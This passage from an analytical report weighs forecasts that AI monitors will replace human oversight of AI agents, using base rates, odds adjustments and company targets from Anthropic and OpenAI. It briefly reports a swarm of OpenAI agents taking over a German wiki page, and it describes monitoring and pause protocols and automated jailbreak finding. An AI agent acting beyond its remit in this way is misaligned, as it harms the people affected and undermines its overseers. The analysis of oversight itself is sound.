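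Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets two goals for automated monitoring, both due on 1 January 2027, the same date as in the version published in May. The first is a system that investigates, with minimal or no human involvement, attempts to misuse Anthropic's products, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of them. The second, called "eyes on everything", is to keep central records of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems. Neither goal includes a target for missed cases or staff hours, so a system that handled a few cases well on one product might satisfy the first.

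Anthropic's *Previous goals* is unusual in keeping old targets alongside their outcomes. In February 2026, the company had "moderate confidence" that by January 2027 it could build a system that was better at finding jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's safeguards) than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. It finished that October. The automated system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, and it took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. This work suits automation because a tester can quickly check whether a jailbreak works.

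Another goal included a review of training data for conflicts with the principles that Anthropic wants its models to follow. The review found nothing that existing checks had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely and retired the goal. The existing checks may have been good, or the new review may have missed the same problems they did. Planting known conflicts in the data would have helped to show which was true.

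Anthropic judged that it had completed four of the five projects that had come due or finished early by October 2026, though it postponed part of one from May to September. That is a good record for a company's stated goals, but some of the goals were only to write a report or start a project.

Both companies benefit if people believe automated oversight will keep up with their models, because that belief makes it easier to justify building stronger ones. They also choose most of what outsiders learn. In the same week that OpenAI announced its research intern, Fortune reported evidence that a swarm of the company's agents had taken over a German wiki page, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed. But OpenAI also wrote in the announcement that it could not assume safety would keep pace and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, which a company interested only in reassurance would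 have left out.

### What independent forecasters expect

Independent forecasters have less to gain, but their questions are broader. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have a proven record of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047.

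AI that could do every desk job could presumably monitor other AI too, but monitoring might be automated decades before the last desk job is. The survey therefore gives only a late upper bound on when that could happen.

| Forecaster | What should happen | By when | Who gains if people believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | Guardian agents take 10% to 15% of the agentic AI market | 2030 | Gartner and vendors |
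| Gartner | Guardian agents disrupt human monitoring | 2029 | Gartner and vendors |
| Anthropic | AI investigates some attacks with little or no human help | 1 January 2027 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | An automated researcher also works on safety | March 2028 | OpenAI |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI outperforms strong professionals in all desk jobs | 2050, if it happens this century | No single group |

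### Turning a forecast into a probability

A reader can discount such forecasts in five steps:

1. Restate the forecast as a stage of delivery, with a date.
2. Count how many past promises reached that stage in time.
3. Estimate the chance as (successes + 1) / (cases + 2).
4. Convert the chance into odds and adjust them for the signs present.
5. Stretch the timetable by past delays, including those of promises still unfulfilled.

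The first step often changes the question. "AI will do most of the monitoring of AI" is already true at OpenAI if "most" means most of the transcripts read. A more useful forecast would be "By the end of 2030, AI monitors will cut the time people spend checking each agent task by at least a third in routine use."

Of the seven older promises compared earlier, only card-fraud scoring and AI readers in breast screening clearly passed a test of that kind. The third step uses Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every possible success rate as equally likely before any cases are known. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a short record never produces a chance of 0% or 100%. Two successes in seven cases give (2 + 1) / (7 + 2), or 33%, which is odds of 1 to 2.

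A sign that doubles the odds makes them 1 to 1 (a 50% probability), and one that halves them makes them 1 to 4 (20%). The table shows the same calculation for three stages.

| Claim about AI monitors | Past promises that got this far | Starting chance | Odds halved | Odds doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies widely adopt them | 3 of 7 | 44% | 29% | 62% |
| They take over the decision or at least a third of the human work per item | 2 of 7 | 33% | 20% | 50% |
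| They cut total human hours | 0 of 7 | 11% | 6% | 20% |

Gartner's market-share forecast belongs in the top row, where the three past cases are intrusion detection, computer-aided detection and card fraud. Doubling the odds for that forecast seems reasonable, because companies that run many agents have no other way to check most of what the agents do. A forecast that companies will need fewer people to watch AI belongs in the bottom row. Nobody has shown a fall in total hours in any of the seven cases, although the breast screening programmes probably reduced the hours spent reading mammograms.

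The second step is hard to apply strictly because only two of the seven promises had a deadline years ahead, and one of those deadlines, for autonomous security centres, may not have passed yet. The counts therefore include any promise that had reached the stage by late 2026, however long it took. This makes the starting chances somewhat too high for a forecast with a date only a few years away.

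### How far the answer moves

Reclassifying one case changes the middle row considerably. If we accept banks' own reports about money laundering, three of the seven cases are successes and the chance rises to 44%. If we don't count AI readers as a success, because a radiologist still reads every mammogram, only one case is a success and the chance falls to 22%. If we count any time saved on any task as a success, five cases are successes and the chance is 67%.

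The estimated chance also depends on which cases are counted. PAPNET and AutoPap for cervical smears and US screening for diabetic eye disease did not meet the one-third test in wide use. Adding them gives two successes in ten and a chance of 25%. Leaving out laundering and security centres as too early to judge gives two in five and 43%. Anthropic's own record of four in five would give 71%, and that record is probably the better guide to the narrow question of whether the company will announce that it has met a goal.

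An estimate of 33% should therefore be read as between a fifth and a half, on a strict definition of success. This range is still informative, because it rules out treating the forecast as nearly certain or absurd.

### Adjusting for the signs

In principle, the size of each adjustment depends on how often the sign appeared among successes compared with failures. For example, four of the five disappointing cases had no measured fall in human hours, while both successes had one. Using the same formula for these small counts, the chance of seeing no measured fall is 5 in 7 for a failure and 1 in 4 for a success. The ratio of the success figure to the failure figure is 0.35, so seeing this sign would lower the chance of success from 1 in 3 (odds of 1 to 2) to about 15%.

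AI monitors also lacked quick ground truth and a field trial with outcomes that matter. All three problems are much the same, since a company that can't find out what its monitor missed can't run a convincing trial either. Treating them as a single sign that roughly halves the odds gives a 20% chance. Multiplying in the last two separately would give about 3%, but would count much the same problem three times. For reviewing code that agents write, the odds should then double from the 20% estimate, because companies already pay developers to do that work, which brings the chance back to 33%.

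Better evidence could soon change these adjustments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains that in November 2026 the company let four outside groups begin evaluating its alignment, safeguards and monitoring. If the groups publish how much the monitors miss and how long people spend on alerts, there would be no reason to keep halving the odds, and a good result could justify doubling them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. This closes a serious gap in coverage but doesn't show how accurate the monitoring is.

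### Stretching the timetable

Dividing the time it took to fulfil a promise by the time its author allowed gives an estimate of delay. OpenAI's research intern arrived on time, for a ratio of 1, and Anthropic's jailbreak finder arrived early, for a ratio of about 0.7. Anyone who looked only at finished projects like these would conclude that forecasts need no allowance for delay.

Two older forecasts show why that would be a mistake. Hinton's five-year forecast about reading scans had only partly come true after ten years. In 2003, Gartner forecast that next-generation firewalls would take over intrusion detection at most large companies within about three years, but six years later they had barely begun to spread. The ratio of actual to forecast time is at least 2 in both cases, and the median ratio for all four forecasts is at least 1.5.

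Doubling the timetable is a reasonable precaution, although four promises are too few to establish the right multiple. Gartner's forecast covered about five and a half years, from June 2025 to the end of 2030, so doubling it moves the date to mid-2036. According to eWeek, OpenAI's chief executive first announced the March 2028 target in October 2025, so doubling that period moves the date to August 2030. A company could use the later dates to plan when it might need fewer reviewers, and the original dates to plan when to have its monitors ready.

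### Whether AI has outgrown the record

A critic could accept this arithmetic and still object that it is based on the wrong kind of software. Computer-aided detection, security playbooks and the radiology products of the 2010s each did a narrow job, and a person had to take over whenever something happened that the designers had not foreseen. A general model can read an unfamiliar log, look up what it doesn't know, write a program to test a hypothesis and explain its conclusion. It also improves at many tasks at once, so a better model can be a better monitor even if no one built it for monitoring. On this view, the earlier tools failed because they were narrow, and forecasters who extrapolate from them will underestimate AI again.

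Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most were too low. In August 2025, Todd, a writer on AI, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but AI reached 94% by September. He also expected AI to score 23% on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, and it reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and the progress they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18.

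The largest errors were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each, in about 2054. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given a 7% chance of that happening by the end of 2027.

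Similarly, AI nearly reached the level forecast by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel while the survey was still open. The institute asked the panel to predict the longest software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, so most of the predicted increase had occurred with more than seven months left in the year.

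Some forecasts were accurate rather than too low. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, reviewed predictions for 2025 and found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%. But forecasters missed by 20 percentage points on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions from 2022, though these covered subjects such as pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI.

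The objection is still a good reason to give the old cases much less weight, and the formula shows how much difference that makes. If each old case counts for half as much as a case involving a general model, the record is equivalent to one success in 3.5 cases, and the chance rises from 33% to 36%. If the old cases count for nothing, the chance is 50%, which is what the formula gives when there is no evidence. Anyone more confident than that needs direct evidence that AI monitors work. Raising the chance from 33% to 80% requires multiplying the odds by eight, so the evidence would have to be eight times as likely if the forecast were going to come true as if it were not.

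The narrowness of past software explains much of what went wrong with security playbooks and early radiology products, but it doesn't explain why nobody can tell how many launderers a bank misses, or why radiologists had more work after ten years of AI. More general models also make the agents being monitored more capable. The objection that past software was narrow is therefore a good reason to raise the estimated chance that hours per item will fall, perhaps by doubling the odds, but a weaker reason to expect total hours to fall.

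### Capability forecasts and deployment forecasts

One reply to the critic is that forecasts of what AI can do have been too low, while forecasts of its use have been too high. On this view, the sceptics are still right about monitoring, because monitoring depends on use. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) defends a similar view, which separates fast progress in AI methods from the much slower spread of AI through organisations.

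Some evidence fits this. Hospitals needed more radiologists, and security teams adopted new technology more slowly than they had planned. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website without named authors, had given final grades to five prominent predictions by September 2026. The only successful one was about a capability, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failed ones included predictions that AI would replace radiologists and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

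But the split does not hold in the larger record. Most forecasters in Todd's comparison expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had $100 billion by July. Both are measures of use, and both forecasts were too low. The ledger's failures also include a prediction about capability, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the loudest public predictions, so its score of one in five is better evidence about loud predictions than about typical ones.

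Recent forecasts of how much people would use AI have been too low, while several prominent forecasts that AI would replace people were too high. Todd adds that most forecasters did not overestimate replacement, and correctly expected no large effect on employment by now. Company leaders tended to be too optimistic and panels too cautious. For AI monitors, this suggests discounting forecasts of adoption lightly and vendors' forecasts of smaller teams heavily.

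### The costs of being wrong

The right response to a forecast depends on the cost of an error as well as its probability. Suppose a company could save $1 million a year by dismissing the people who check its agents, but would suffer $10 million a year in additional harm if its AI monitors proved unreliable. It should dismiss them only if it is more than 90% confident in the monitors, and none of the estimates above comes near that.

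Now suppose the company could spend $1 million on building AI monitors and would lose $10 million if it needed them and didn't have them. Building them is worthwhile if the chance of needing them is above 10%, and that chance is high for any company that uses many agents. According to AgilePoint's summary of its guide, Gartner predicts that by 2028 a Fortune 500 company will have more than 150,000 agents, up from fewer than 15. If each agent produced one log a day that took five minutes to read, reading them all would take about 1,560 full-time readers. The prediction looks too high, but a company with a hundredth as many agents would still need 16.

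The same uncertain forecast can justify both building AI monitors now and keeping the human reviewers. A company that waited for proof before building anything would repeat the mistake Gartner made about intrusion detection in 2003.

OpenAI's newer monitoring system shows how a company can limit the damage from both kinds of error. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor OpenAI described in March read sessions only after they had ended. By August, simple detectors were inspecting the model's internal activity as it produced each word or word fragment, and passing anything suspicious to AI investigators that cost more to run. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the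 activity. An unnecessary pause usually does less harm than a missed breach. But all three teams have to be reachable at any hour, however rarely the system pages them, so better detection alone would not remove this part of the human work.

Restrictions may also hold up less research than the idle computers suggest. On 7 August, OpenAI limited where researchers could run its Astra models because of their possible hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, but researchers used more for other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Research on Astra was still delayed, and work that moves to other models also needs monitoring.

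Dismissing reviewers is harder to undo than pausing an agent. A company can resume a paused task within minutes of finding that the alarm was false. But if it dismisses its reviewers and then finds that its AI monitors have been missing serious misbehaviour, it will need them back, because they know how its agents fail. To test more safely whether reviewers are still necessary, the company can have them check a random sample of the work the AI monitor has cleared, without telling them its verdict, and count the misbehaviour they find.
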